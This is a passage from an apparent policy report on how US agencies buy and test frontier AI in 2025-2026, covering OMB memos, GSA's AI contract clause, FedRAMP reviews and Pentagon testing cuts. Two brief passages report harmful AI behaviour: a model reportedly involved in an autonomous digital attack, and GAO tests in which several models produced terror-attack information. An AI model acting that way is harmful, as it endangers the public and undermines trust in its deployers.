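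Sellers set most of the known limits on use, such as the 60-day window for advanced models in the first ChatGPT offer. These limits held down the sellers' costs, but agencies got little practice in setting their own because a dollar bought a year's access however much their staff used it.

The OpenAI agreement should eventually produce better evidence. According to Bot Mutiny, it requires the company to give GSA data on use and savings, and includes a checkpoint after one year. GSA could use the data to publish typical consumption for different kinds of work, which would help agencies that are forecasting for the first time. But a checkpoint in October 2027 would come after the first fiscal year of metered prices had ended, which would be too late to help an agency that ran out of money in May.

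## The White House and GSA rules for buying AI

The spending limits apply to anything an agency buys. On April 3, 2025, OMB also issued two memoranda with rules specifically for AI. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), known as M-25-21, covers how agencies use AI, and *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), known as M-25-22, covers how they buy it. The rules on use apply to most civilian AI, however an agency obtained it. The rules on buying leave more out, and they mostly did not cover the one-dollar offers.

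### Using AI: M-25-21

Each agency had to appoint a chief AI officer to promote AI, advise the agency head, maintain the agency's inventory of AI uses and track the riskiest uses. Some duties apply only to the 24 large agencies covered by the Chief Financial Officers Act, according to JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*.

| Deadline | Who | What |
|---|---|---|
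| June 2, 2025 | All agencies | Appoint a chief AI officer |
| July 2, 2025 | The 24 large agencies | Set up an AI governance board |
| September 30, 2025 | All agencies | Publish a compliance plan |
| September 30, 2025 | The 24 large agencies | Publish an AI strategy |
| December 29, 2025 | All agencies | Adopt a policy on generative AI |
| April 3, 2026 | All agencies | Apply the minimum practices to high-impact AI |

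AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on certain interests, including human life, critical infrastructure, classified information, civil rights, privacy, and access to housing, credit, jobs or government services. In M-25-22, OMB restates the test as "the primary basis", which is narrower because a decision can have only one primary basis but several principal ones.

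Whether AI counts as high-impact depends on how an agency uses it. Using ChatGPT to draft emails at a benefits agency is not high-impact, but the use becomes high-impact if caseworkers start denying claims mainly because of its summaries, even though the agency has bought nothing new. A chief AI officer can easily miss this change when the whole staff has a general-purpose assistant.

Before starting a high-impact use, the agency must test the system under realistic conditions. An agency that rents a frontier model can't examine its code or training data, so OMB lets it query the model and study the answers, or give the vendor test data and get the results back. The agency must also write an impact assessment covering the system's purpose, expected benefits, data quality, costs and likely effects on people. Someone who did not develop the system must review it before an official accepts the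 risk.

Afterward the agency has to monitor the system, train the people who run it, make sure humans can intervene, and seek feedback from users and the public. It must also give people affected by a decision a way to appeal. According to the National Law Review, an agency must pause or stop any high-impact use that doesn't meet these requirements.

The chief AI officer can waive a requirement for a particular use after finding in writing that meeting it would increase the overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The agency must report the waiver to OMB and publish it with a justification. The officer who grants these waivers also has the job of promoting AI. Small, time-limited pilots can also skip the minimum practices if the officer certifies them and the people involved have agreed to take part.

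Outsiders can't easily check compliance, because each agency publishes its own documents. GSA has posted a strategy and a compliance plan, and HHS released its strategy in December 2025, about two months late. No reliable public count of waivers exists, and an agency that has published none may have met every requirement or failed to identify a use as high-impact. The inventories are also unreliable, given the omissions in Treasury's.

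M-25-21 replaced a March 2024 memo that had separate categories for AI affecting rights and AI affecting safety. The earlier memo also required agencies to look for and reduce unlawful discrimination, notify people of adverse decisions and, where practicable, let them opt out in favor of a human. OMB merged the categories and dropped those duties, but kept testing, impact assessments, appeals and waivers. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* emphasizes what stayed the same, while the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) describes the new approach as more flexible and driven by the agencies.

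### Buying AI: M-25-22

The purchasing memo replaced one from September 2024. It applies to contracts awarded under a solicitation (a published request for offers) issued on or after September 30, 2025. It also applies to older contracts if agencies exercise an option to extend them after that date. It excludes common commercial products with embedded AI, such as a word processor that corrects spelling. A word processor that people use mainly for its AI is probably covered.

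A purchase under the memo starts with a team drawn from contracting, security, privacy, legal and other staff. The team lists the risks and decides whether the agency is likely to use the system in high-impact ways. Officials then research the market, including companies new to government, and where practicable see the product demonstrated in conditions close to those staff will work in. OMB wants them to look for obstacles to leaving a supplier before they choose one.

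The agency should use the solicitation to disclose any expected high-impact use and ask for terms that reduce lock-in. A footnote lists pricing practices that agencies may reward when they compare offers, such as uniform public prices and no minimum spending, bulk pricing or exclusive discounts. Officials must test the proposed systems "to the greatest extent practicable" before choosing one.

The contract itself must cover several subjects:

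- Data: the vendor may not use non-public agency inputs, or the resulting outputs, to train commercial or public models without the agency's explicit consent.
- Intellectual property: the contract must state what each side owns, and the agency must keep access to whatever it needs to run and monitor the system.
- Lock-in: protections can include knowledge transfer, portable data and models, rights to code written under the contract, and transparent licensing and prices.
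- Testing: the agency must be able to evaluate the system regularly, using its own test data, which the vendor should not be able to see.

OMB also encourages agencies to require vendors to give notice of new features and to restore the previous version if an update performs badly. These optional terms would help with a frontier model that the developer keeps changing after the sale.

During the contract, the agency should periodically compare the system's value with its risks and costs, and decide in advance what would make it stop using it. Once the agency decides not to renew, it should work with the vendor on transferring data and on when access will end. HHS could not have followed that procedure in March 2026, because it lost access to Claude within hours.

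FAS has found that AI guidance, added to the FAR, can be hard to follow, particularly on when in a purchase an agency should assess risk. The two 2025 memos don't fully solve this problem. Under M-25-22, an agency is supposed to make an early guess about whether its use of the AI will be high-impact, but the full assessment under M-25-21 is due before deployment, which may be long after the agency has signed the contract.

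### The guidance on "unbiased AI"

In July 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to buy only large language models (LLMs) that follow two "unbiased AI principles". The first, truth-seeking, requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. The second, ideological neutrality, bars developers from intentionally building partisan judgments into a model's outputs unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

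OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), or M-26-04, turned the order into contract requirements on December 11. Agencies had to update their purchasing policies by March 11, 2026. They must ask each vendor for its acceptable use policy, a document describing the model or its data, user guides, and a way to report biased answers. They can also request the model's system prompts (its standing instructions), its content filters or the results of bias tests. The contract should let the agency terminate for default if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. The guidance expires after two years unless OMB extends it.

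Leading developers already publish most of the four required items, so the minimum is easy to meet. The items also give an agency little evidence of whether a model is biased. Hickok (2026) criticizes OMB in Lawfare for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. Agencies need to amend those contracts only "to the extent practicable" until they extend them. An agency could test a model itself, but OMB gives no score or standard test for telling a neutral model from a biased one.

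### Which purchases the memos reach

None of the three memos covers national security systems, though OMB encourages agencies to apply the bias guidance to those systems where practicable. By law, national security systems include classified systems and systems for intelligence, military command and weapons. The exemption generally doesn't apply to routine business software for payroll, logistics or personnel unless it is classified. M-25-22 also exempts the intelligence agencies altogether.

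| Route | M-25-21 (use) | M-25-22 (buying) | M-26-04 (bias) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSA schedule order | Applies | Unclear if the order had no solicitation of its own | Applies to orders after December 11, 2025 |
| Free trial with no contract | Applies, but a qualifying pilot can skip the minimum practices | Probably does not apply | Probably does not apply |
| Defense OTA | Applies outside national security systems | Unclear outside national security systems | Unclear outside national security systems |

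It is unclear whether M-25-22 and M-26-04 apply to OTAs, because OMB wrote the first for contracts and the second for procurement, and an OTA is legally not a procurement contract. M-25-21 doesn't have this problem because it covers AI that an agency develops, uses or acquires. It would probably apply if the Defense Department used one of its 2025 prototypes for unclassified logistics paperwork, but it would not apply to an intelligence tool built under the same agreement. The military has its own policies on testing and responsible AI.

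The one-dollar offers probably did not violate M-25-22, mainly because GSA made them before the memo took effect, on a contract whose solicitation was much older. Agencies placed many of their orders after September 30, and federal rules generally treat an order as a contract. But M-25-22 applies only to awards that follow a solicitation, and an agency can place a one-dollar order without issuing one.

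The offers met some of the memo's standards anyway. They had public prices, no commitment to further spending and, in OpenAI's case, a policy against training on customer data. But they did not meet its standards for preventing lock-in, because they had no published renewal price or promise of data export. A flat price for a whole department, open only to government, also resembles the bulk pricing and exclusive discounts that OMB advised agencies to be wary of. That advice was optional, and the full contract terms may contain protections that GSA's announcements left out. Still, OMB had published the memo four months before the first offer, so GSA could have negotiated to its standards early.

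The bias guidance applies more clearly, because OMB extended it to "any solicitation or order" for an LLM. An agency that ordered ChatGPT for a dollar in June 2026 therefore had to include the bias terms. Agencies don't routinely publish their orders, so it is unknown whether they did. A competitor would struggle to enforce any of the memos, because GAO generally does not treat a breach of internal White House policy as grounds for a protest.

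### GSA's contract clause

GSA could solve part of this problem by putting the terms in the schedule contracts, which would apply them to every order. On March 6, 2026, a week after the president's order against Anthropic, it released a draft clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), and planned to add it to the schedule within weeks. After companies objected, GSA delayed the clause and extended the comment period to April 3, according to GovWin's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026).

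On June 17 GSA published a revision in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and took comments until August 3. The table draws on the first draft and two law firms' accounts of the revision: *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* by Crowell & Moring (2026) and *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* by Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026).

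| Subject | March draft | June draft |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Any purchase of AI capabilities | LLMs that process government data, unless incidental or embedded in a common commercial product |
| Data rights | Government owns inputs, outputs and custom work; no training on its data | The same, plus a ban on selling the data; the company keeps its own "background data" |
| Permitted uses | "Any lawful Government purpose" | Only the purposes in the contract or order |
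| Refusals | Model may not refuse because of the company's discretionary policies | The same |
| Foreign and open-source parts | No components made or controlled by non-US entities | Maximize use of US-controlled models; incidental foreign parts allowed if they pose no security or control risk |
| Disclosure | Documents on the system's logic, testing and known biases | Similar documents, but no source code, model weights or trade secrets |
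| Removal costs after a bias violation | Company pays reasonable costs | Capped, and only after written notice and a failure to fix the problem |

The June draft was much closer to an ordinary commercial license, but it kept the rule against refusals, which is in tension with the bias guidance. M-26-04 requires agencies to collect a developer's acceptable use policy, while the draft clause would have stopped the developer from enforcing discretionary parts of that policy by having the model refuse requests. GSA specified that a company would not have to retrain its model to comply.

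Both drafts went further than M-25-22 on data. They barred companies from using government data to inform their sales, pricing or business strategy, which would have limited what a developer could learn from a cheap trial. Under the March draft, a company could still bill by usage, because token totals did not count as government data if they revealed nothing about how the government worked. Both drafts also required companies to let agencies export conversations, uploaded files and knowledge bases in open formats, which would have filled one of the main gaps in the one-dollar offers. Neither draft covered renewal prices.

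### Objections and GSA's answers

The Professional Services Council (PSC 2026), a trade group for federal contractors, warned in March that the clause could limit agencies' access to commercial AI and conflicted with OMB's guidance. By August PSC had welcomed the narrower license and the new approach to foreign ownership, but it still called some obligations unworkable for companies that release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download.

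The main dispute was over who should be responsible for a model that one company makes and another sells. The June draft required the main contractor to pass ("flow down") duties to developers, operators, integrators and service providers. The developer of a free model may have no relationship with the government and never see its data. Nvidia argued that such developers could not accept the duties and that their models would therefore be excluded from federal contracts (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). Palantir, which sells a platform running other companies' models, objected to being held responsible for models it didn't control. It asked GSA to withdraw the rule and argued that GSA had no authority to make a government-wide rule.

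Nvidia and Palantir each had an interest in placing the responsibility on others, but they identified a real problem. An agency that buys an open-weight model through a platform may have no contract with anyone who can explain how the developer trained the model. Palantir's argument about authority is harder to assess because GSA's regulation formally governs only GSA's own contracts, but agencies across the government order AI through those contracts.

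GSA had said in March that it would consider comments without formally responding to them, so its answers are mostly in the final text. It issued that text at the end of September as a class deviation, a change to its own purchasing regulation that can take effect before formal rulemaking. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reported several changes:

- The duties now pass down only to subcontractors that handle government data, much as Nvidia had proposed.
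- Contractors need not pass foreign-control rules down to fully open models, which publish their code and training data as well as their weights. Models that publish only their weights, such as Meta's Llama, don't get this exception.
- The clause covers AI-enabled document and productivity tools that the government buys, but generally not AI that contractors use internally.
- The government can suspend use of a model at any time. The June draft had allowed suspension only until the company fixed the performance problem.
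- A company's liability for removal costs after a termination for cause is limited to 25 percent of the affected order.

Under the last limit, the company would owe at most 25 cents on a one-dollar order, however much the agency spent on removing the product. On a $1.785 million token order like the one in the earlier budget example, the limit would be about $446,000.

GSA also removed most references to the "unbiased AI principles". The contractor must now use "reasonable efforts" to make the model prioritize accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity. Jessica Tillipman welcomed the change in *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026). She thought it reflected how unworkable the requirement had been, technically and as a contract term. GSA had also adopted something close to her test for protecting records that together reveal how the government uses AI, even when no single record does.

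Civil liberties groups were more cautious. The government can still test models for "unsolicited ideological content", a phrase that Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation said could mean very different things to different people. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought officials could still use the accuracy requirement to put political pressure on a vendor, though they would have less room to do so than under the earlier drafts. Their concern is reasonable because the drafts let GSA keep its tests secret, and the final clause lets it suspend a model without first proving a violation. A GSA spokesperson replied that the agency had been "highly collaborative" and was clarifying definitions and reducing duplicate burdens.

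The clause took effect on October 19, 2026. Contracting officers may add it to existing contracts but don't have to. GSA planned to add it to the schedule's standard terms on November 6, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. GSA still has to go through formal rulemaking, with another round of comments, and has given no date for it. OpenAI's metered offer came more than a month before the clause took effect and Anthropic's came eight days after, so an agency ordering from either should check whether its contract includes the clause.

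## Testing and security review on the fast routes

OMB's memos and GSA's clause leave each agency to judge whether a model is good enough for the job. For major weapons, Congress requires operational testing, in which ordinary users try the system in realistic conditions and an office with no part in the purchase checks the results. Agencies that buy frontier AI on the GSA schedule or through an OTA almost never have to run such a test, mainly because the law never covered such purchases. They do need a security review, but it covers how the supplier protects data, not whether the model's answers are right.

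### What the law requires for weapons

Section 139 of title 10 of the U.S. Code, *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*, defines operational testing as a field test of weapons, equipment or munitions under realistic combat conditions, to find out whether typical troops could use them effectively in combat. A radio might reach its required range in a laboratory but fail in the field because soldiers wearing gloves can't work the controls.

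A comparable test of an AI assistant that summarizes intelligence reports would give the assistant to ordinary analysts with their usual workload, incomplete documents and a deadline. The testers would measure whether the analysts reached better conclusions and whether they caught the assistant's mistakes. Benchmark scores can't show whether analysts catch mistakes, because benchmarks test only the model.

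To keep testing independent, the law also bars employees of a contractor that worked on a system from running its operational tests, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 10, Armed Forces*, a summary of the statute. Tests based only on simulations or document analysis don't count as operational tests.

The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees this work. Congress created the office in 1983 after scandals over the M16 rifle and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun, according to a letter to Defense Secretary Hegseth released by Senator Warren's office (2026). The military services run most of the tests. The Director approves the plans for the most important ones and reports the results to the Secretary and Congress. A major weapon program generally can't go beyond a small first production run until its operational testing is complete.

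The office must oversee every major defense acquisition program and any other program that the Director or the Secretary designates, according to *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*, a fact sheet from the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight. A program usually counts as major only if it will cost at least several hundred million dollars to develop or billions to buy.

### Where commercial AI falls outside

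None of the four 2025 prototype agreements reaches that size, even at its $200 million ceiling. A one-dollar subscription is far smaller, and an office chatbot is hard to classify as a weapon. Programs on the software acquisition pathway, which Hegseth told the department to use in March 2025, don't count as major programs unless a senior official decides otherwise. They still have to plan for frequent, largely automated tests and get user feedback, but the program office usually runs those tests itself, so they are less independent.

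The Director could still choose to oversee a frontier AI program of any size, but the office's record with other fast programs suggests this is unlikely. The "middle tier" of acquisition is a separate route for prototypes and weapons that the department wants to field within about five years. Congress provided $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 for more oversight of middle-tier efforts, but by February 2026 the office oversaw only 15 of roughly 110. According to the letter from Senator Warren's office, GAO identified concerns that the services might be using the middle tier and other rapid prototyping to avoid operational tests. The AI agreements probably didn't have that purpose, because the testing requirement wouldn't have applied to them under any route.

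The table separates the checks that officials have weakened or removed from those that rarely applied to frontier AI in the first place.

| Check | Did it apply to frontier AI? | What has changed |
|---|---|---|
| Operational testing of major weapons | Only to AI inside such a weapon | Same rule, fewer staff to oversee it |
| Testing at the Director's choice | Possible but never required | Less likely since the 2025 staff cut |
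| Pentagon test rules not based on a statute | Depends on the system | A board can waive them since January 2026 |
| An agency sponsor for FedRAMP | Yes, for cloud services | Dropped under the faster 20x process |
| An agency's own security authorization | Yes | Still required |
| OMB's tests for high-impact AI | Yes, outside national security systems | In force since April 2026 |

Most civilian agencies have no office like the Director's, so OMB's rules are the main testing requirement for the one-dollar products.

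### The 2025 cut to the testing office

On May 27, 2025, Hegseth ordered staff cuts at the Pentagon's operational testing office. The Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) cites an internal review that found redundant and non-essential functions that no statute required and that slowed weapons delivery. Hegseth expected to save $300 million a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon's Independent Test Office* (2025). The office had 94 people, 82 of them civilians, and the order limited it to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, according to Military Times's *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025).

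GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) tracks the authorized civilian positions, which include vacancies.

| Part of the office | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
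| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

The department had therefore restored about a quarter of the lost positions by January 2026. The cyber team, whose work is probably closest to commercial AI, was nearly back to its old size. (The letter to Hegseth cites the same GAO review for a starting figure of 126 civilian positions, without explaining the difference.)

POGO objected that the order also ended the office's authority to hire the contractors who had filled gaps in its expertise. GAO later found some of the problems that critics had predicted. The number of programs on the oversight list fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, though GAO attributes the drop to several factors. GAO said that the changes streamlined some processes, but that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programs. For about two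 months, the staff also couldn't access test data that a contractor, the Institute for Defense Analyses, managed for them.

Congress responded in the December 2025 defense authorization act, which requires the department to request enough money for the Director to carry out the office's legal duties. In the August 2026 letter, the signers complained that the department had still not justified the cut or provided the analysis Congress had required. They also said that all the office's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website by July 31. The signers opposed the cut, but most of their evidence about its effects came from GAO.

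The order changed little for the AI products agencies were already buying, because the office had no duty to test them. It matters more for what the department could do next, because an office struggling to oversee 173 weapon programs is unlikely to test a general-purpose chatbot voluntarily.

### Orders to deploy models faster

In a January 2026 AI strategy memo, Hegseth directed CDAO to arrange with suppliers for the latest models to be in use within 30 days of their public release (Department of War, 2026). He made this a "primary procurement criterion" for future purchases, so a supplier that needs longer for testing could lose business.

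The memo lists testing, certification and security authorizations among the "blockers" that officials must eliminate when they cause delays. It also created a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. Hegseth said the department now treated such barriers as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences," according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. The board can't waive the operational testing statutes, but those rarely apply to commercial AI, so it can waive many of the tests that might apply to a chatbot.

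The memo requires CDAO to measure how quickly the department deploys AI, how much people use it and how it affects their missions, but not its error rates. CDAO must also write benchmarks for "model objectivity".

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, puts more emphasis on testing. It tells defense and intelligence agencies to adopt advanced AI models rapidly, but it also requires "testing, evaluation, validation, and verification". It gave the Pentagon, acting through the National Security Agency, and the director of national intelligence 120 days, until October 3, to submit standard test methods for review. The memorandum allows officials to classify these methods, so outsiders may never see them.

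*AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) criticizes the memorandum for naming no office responsible for ensuring that AI is reliable and for directing no money to the work. The criticism is largely fair, since the memorandum specifies who must write the methods but not who must run the tests. The one-month deadline for deploying new models, which the paper attributes to the memorandum, comes from the January strategy and does not appear in the memorandum's public text.

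One clause in the memorandum could lead to more testing. It requires agencies to ensure that no company can materially modify an AI system that troops depend on without the government's "knowledge and approval". Someone would have to examine each significant update before approving it, which would be hard to do well within 30 days without a test already prepared.

### What a security review checks

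FedRAMP reviews a cloud product once for the whole government, but each agency makes its own decision to accept the remaining risk, called an authorization to operate (ATO). In 2026, FedRAMP began calling its own approval a "certification" to avoid confusion with an ATO, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026). Certifications now come in four classes. Class A is for newcomers, and classes B, C and D replace the old low, moderate and high levels.

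FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026) lists what the newer process examines: who can open which data, how the company logs changes, how it responds to break-ins, whether it can restore its backups, and how it watches for weaknesses in other companies' software. An assessor first checks that the company has done what its documents describe, then that those measures work. For access controls, this could mean reading the settings and then trying to open a file from an account that shouldn't have access.

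No indicator on the list measures the accuracy of a model's answers. A chatbot that invents court cases could meet every indicator if its answers stayed confidential. An agency official could consider accuracy before granting an ATO, but the ATO is mainly a decision about security risk.

FedRAMP also certifies the service, not the model inside it. Anthropic tells its government customers that models are software components that run within certified environments. A developer can therefore add a new model to a service that is already approved. OpenAI added its GPT-5.6 models to ChatGPT Enterprise for government users in August 2026. *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* (Kelley, 2026) notes that this was only weeks after one of the advanced models had been involved in an autonomous digital attack.

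### The faster FedRAMP process

FedRAMP's old authorization process was too slow for products that change every few months. FedRAMP (2025) admitted in a review of its own work that final authorizations were taking more than a year, and sometimes nearly two. It had approved only a little over 350 services in 13 years.

The new process, FedRAMP 20x, replaces much of the written description of a company's security with measured results and automates many of the checks. It also drops the rule that a company must find an agency sponsor, according to GSA's *AI in Action* (2025). That rule had favored companies that already had government customers.

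In August 2025 FedRAMP opened a priority line for AI assistants. To qualify, a product had to be on the GSA schedule and have either demand from at least five large agencies or a recommendation from the government's council of chief information officers. The company also had to show it could meet the 20x requirements within two months. The one-dollar OneGov offers probably helped developers qualify by increasing demand from agencies. ChatGPT Enterprise was the first product accepted. OpenAI planned to finish by early November but received its certification on January 9, 2026, which was still much faster than the old process.

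FedRAMP's reviews have weaknesses that a faster timetable doesn't fix. *The Federal Government Is Rushing Toward AI* (Dudley, 2026) describes a conflict of interest: the companies under review pay the "independent" assessors. *Federal Cyber Experts Thought Microsoft's Cloud Was "a Pile of Shit"* (Dudley and Burke, 2026) reports that FedRAMP approved a large Microsoft cloud product even though the company couldn't fully explain how it protected sensitive data. That approval came under the older process, so long reviews and heavy paperwork didn't guarantee careful decisions either. Measured evidence may be an improvement if assessors are willing to fail the companies that pay them.

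### Products offered before they had authorization

When GSA announced the first one-dollar offers, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had no FedRAMP authorizations of their own, according to FedScoop's *The government wants to fast-track security reviews for AI companies*. Some of their products were available through other companies' authorized clouds.

| Product | Status when first offered | Later status |
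|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Enterprise | Not authorized | Certified January 2026; moderate level by April 2026 |
| Claude for Government | High level, apparently through an authorized host | Still high level |
| Claude Enterprise | Not authorized | Still not authorized in 2026, according to Anthropic |
| Gemini for Government | No separate 20x certification | Class B (low), January 2026 |
| Grok for Government | xAI had no authorization of its own | Unclear; the FedRAMP-aligned version costs extra |
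| Perplexity Enterprise Pro | In the priority line | Class C (moderate), autumn 2026 |

OpenAI (2026) announced the moderate authorization for ChatGPT Enterprise and its API on April 27, more than eight months into the one-dollar offer. Will (2026) reports in *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification* that Perplexity was the first company to earn a Class C certification under the full 20x rules rather than the pilot. An Anthropic product had begun the 20x process by then, but FedRAMP listed it as not yet certified.

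Agencies didn't necessarily break any rule by ordering these products early. An agency can grant its own authorization to operate (ATO) without waiting for FedRAMP, and GSA was open to sharing its ChatGPT security file with agencies that wanted to do this. But staff were not supposed to enter federal information until their agency had authorized the tool. Ask Sage's complaint about security is therefore little evidence of how any particular agency used the products.

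It's hard to check which agencies completed this step. FedRAMP lists only one agency authorization for ChatGPT, and its *Gemini for Government* page lists two, although several large departments have deployed each product. The most likely explanation is poor records. According to Will, FedRAMP concedes that it lacks the data to show how widely agencies use products from the 20x pilot.

### What else could fill the gap

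CDAO is best placed to test models for military work because it knows the tasks and has access to classified data. But it also chose the 2025 suppliers, and it is judged on speed under the January strategy. The Pentagon office created to oversee responsible use of AI is too small to make up for this. By February 2026 it had filled three of its ten positions (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*).

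The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation is more independent, since it doesn't buy the models. It tests frontier models with the developers' consent, mostly for dangers such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. A model could pass those tests and still summarize benefit claims badly. The center's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, has also started a platform that grades models in selected areas using private data (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). Keeping the data private makes it harder for developers to train models on the answers, but the grades will help an agency only if its work resembles one of the selected areas.

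Developers run far more tests than anyone else and often publish results when they release a model, but they choose what to test and what to publish, and they generally don't have an agency's files or staff. GAO has tested models after agencies adopted them, and found that Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok all produced information that could help with a terrorist attack, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026).

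None of these tests measures how a particular agency's employees perform when they rely on a model. OMB's rules require a test closer to that for high-impact uses, but the agency runs it itself.

### Whether faster buying has to mean less testing

There is a strong case for testing faster than the old timetable allowed. If a test takes a year and the developer replaces the model every few months, the results describe a product that nobody uses anymore. Waiting also keeps staff on an older model that may make more mistakes. Hegseth's strategy proposes learning from use instead, by putting AI in operators' hands and gathering feedback "within days not years". This approach suits software better than aircraft, because a supplier can correct a software fault for every user at once.

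Kane and Chaudhry accept much of this argument. They call the barriers the Pentagon removed "long overdue for removal" and consider a single test before deployment obsolete for models that keep changing. But they object that the department built nothing to replace it. By their count, the number of frontier AI suppliers cleared for its most highly classified networks rose from one to eight in May 2026, with no matching increase in evaluation staff or facilities. They also warn that people defer too readily to a model that writes fluently and gives precise details.

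They cite a benchmark on which models gave false answers to 27 to 85 percent of short factual questions. It dates from spring 2025, so those rates are a poor guide to the models agencies use now. The wide range still supports their view that an agency can't assume a model is reliable at one task just because it did well at another.

Feedback from users can't entirely replace testing, because people report only the errors they notice. An employee who trusts a wrong summary won't report it, so someone needs to compare the model's answers with ones known to be right.

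Testing can be quick. Suppose a benefits agency keeps 400 case files and a list of the facts that a good summary of each must contain. Whenever the developer changes the model, the agency has it summarize the files again. If the share of summaries with a serious error rises from 5 to 10 percent, the count goes from 20 to 40, a difference that chance alone would produce less than once in a hundred comparisons. With only 50 files, the count would go from two or three to five, which could easily be chance. At ten minutes per summary, grading all 400 takes about 67 hours, so two people could finish within a week.

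An agency can finish a test like this within the Pentagon's 30-day deadline only if it has prepared the files beforehand. The test also doesn't show whether caseworkers catch the remaining errors. To learn that, the agency would need a trial with real users, which it could run before the first deployment and repeat when the work changes substantially. The department therefore needs more capacity for testing, as the critics say, but the defenders of speed are right that it shouldn't rebuild the old test cycle.

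### Whether a skipped test has caused a failure

No public investigation appears to have traced a frontier model's failure in government to a test that an agency skipped. The 2026 letter to Hegseth does not name a weapon that failed because of the staff cut either, but it quotes GAO's warning that the cut increases the risk of weapons reaching troops with "undocumented shortfalls".

This is only weak evidence that the missing tests don't matter. An agency that never measured a model's error rate would have trouble noticing that it was high, and much of the military's use is classified. To prove that a missing test led to a mistake, an investigator would have to show that a reasonable test would have revealed the problem and that officials would have acted on the result.

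## Favoritism, conflicts of interest and political exclusion

Both fast routes give officials wide discretion over which AI companies the government deals with. Critics say officials have used that discretion to help companies with friends in the administration, especially Elon Musk's xAI, and to punish Anthropic. No court or published investigation appears to have found that an official broke conflict-of-interest law in awarding a frontier AI agreement. A federal judge found part of the government's action against Anthropic unlawful, but an appeals court upheld another part.

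### The rules on conflicts

The main criminal conflict-of-interest statute, 18 U.S.C. 208, bars executive branch employees from taking part "personally and substantially" in a contract or other particular matter if they know it affects their own finances. The ban also covers matters they know affect the finances of a spouse, a minor child, a business partner, an outside employer or a company with which they are discussing a job. It does not cover the interests of adult children, and it does not apply to the president or vice president. A violation can bring up to a year in prison, or up to five years if willful.

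An employee with a conflict can sell the asset, stay out of the matter (recusal) or get a written waiver beforehand. The official who appointed the employee can grant a waiver only after finding that the interest is too small to be likely to affect the employee's work. Agencies must release waivers on request. The Office of Government Ethics has long exempted holdings of up to $15,000 in publicly traded stock.

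Special government employees are temporary staff an agency expects to work no more than 130 days in a year. They can keep outside jobs and salaries, but section 208 still applies to them. Those on advisory committees can get a waiver more easily, if the appointing official certifies that the need for their services outweighs the potential conflict.

Under a separate ethics regulation, employees should generally stay out of a matter if a reasonable person would question their impartiality, for example because it involves a company they worked for within the past year. Breaking this rule can lead to discipline but is not a crime.

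Procurement integrity law (41 U.S.C. 2101–2107) bars officials from disclosing a company's bid or the government's evaluations before an award, and bars anyone from knowingly obtaining them. It also restricts job talks between officials and bidders.

Organizational conflicts of interest involve the company rather than the official. A contractor has one if it helped write the requirement it is bidding on, would have to judge its own product, or gained useful information from other government work that its rivals could not get.

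| Rule | GSA schedule orders | Defense OTAs |
|---|---|---|
| Section 208 | Applies | Applies |
| Impartiality regulation | Applies | Applies |
| Procurement integrity law | Applies, but the limits on job talks start at $350,000 | Applies to prototype agreements, because section 4022 extends it to them |
| FAR rules on organizational conflicts | Apply | Apply only if officials write them into the agreement |

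The last row matters for the 2025 AI prototypes because the developers agreed to advise the department on where AI is heading, and OpenAI agreed to place engineers with military units. A company in that position could influence what the department decides it needs and then sell it a product to meet that need. Under a standard contract, the contracting officer would have to look for this problem and deal with it. Under an OTA, the protection depends on the agreement's wording, and the government has redacted much of the text it has released.

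### xAI's agreements and Musk's government role

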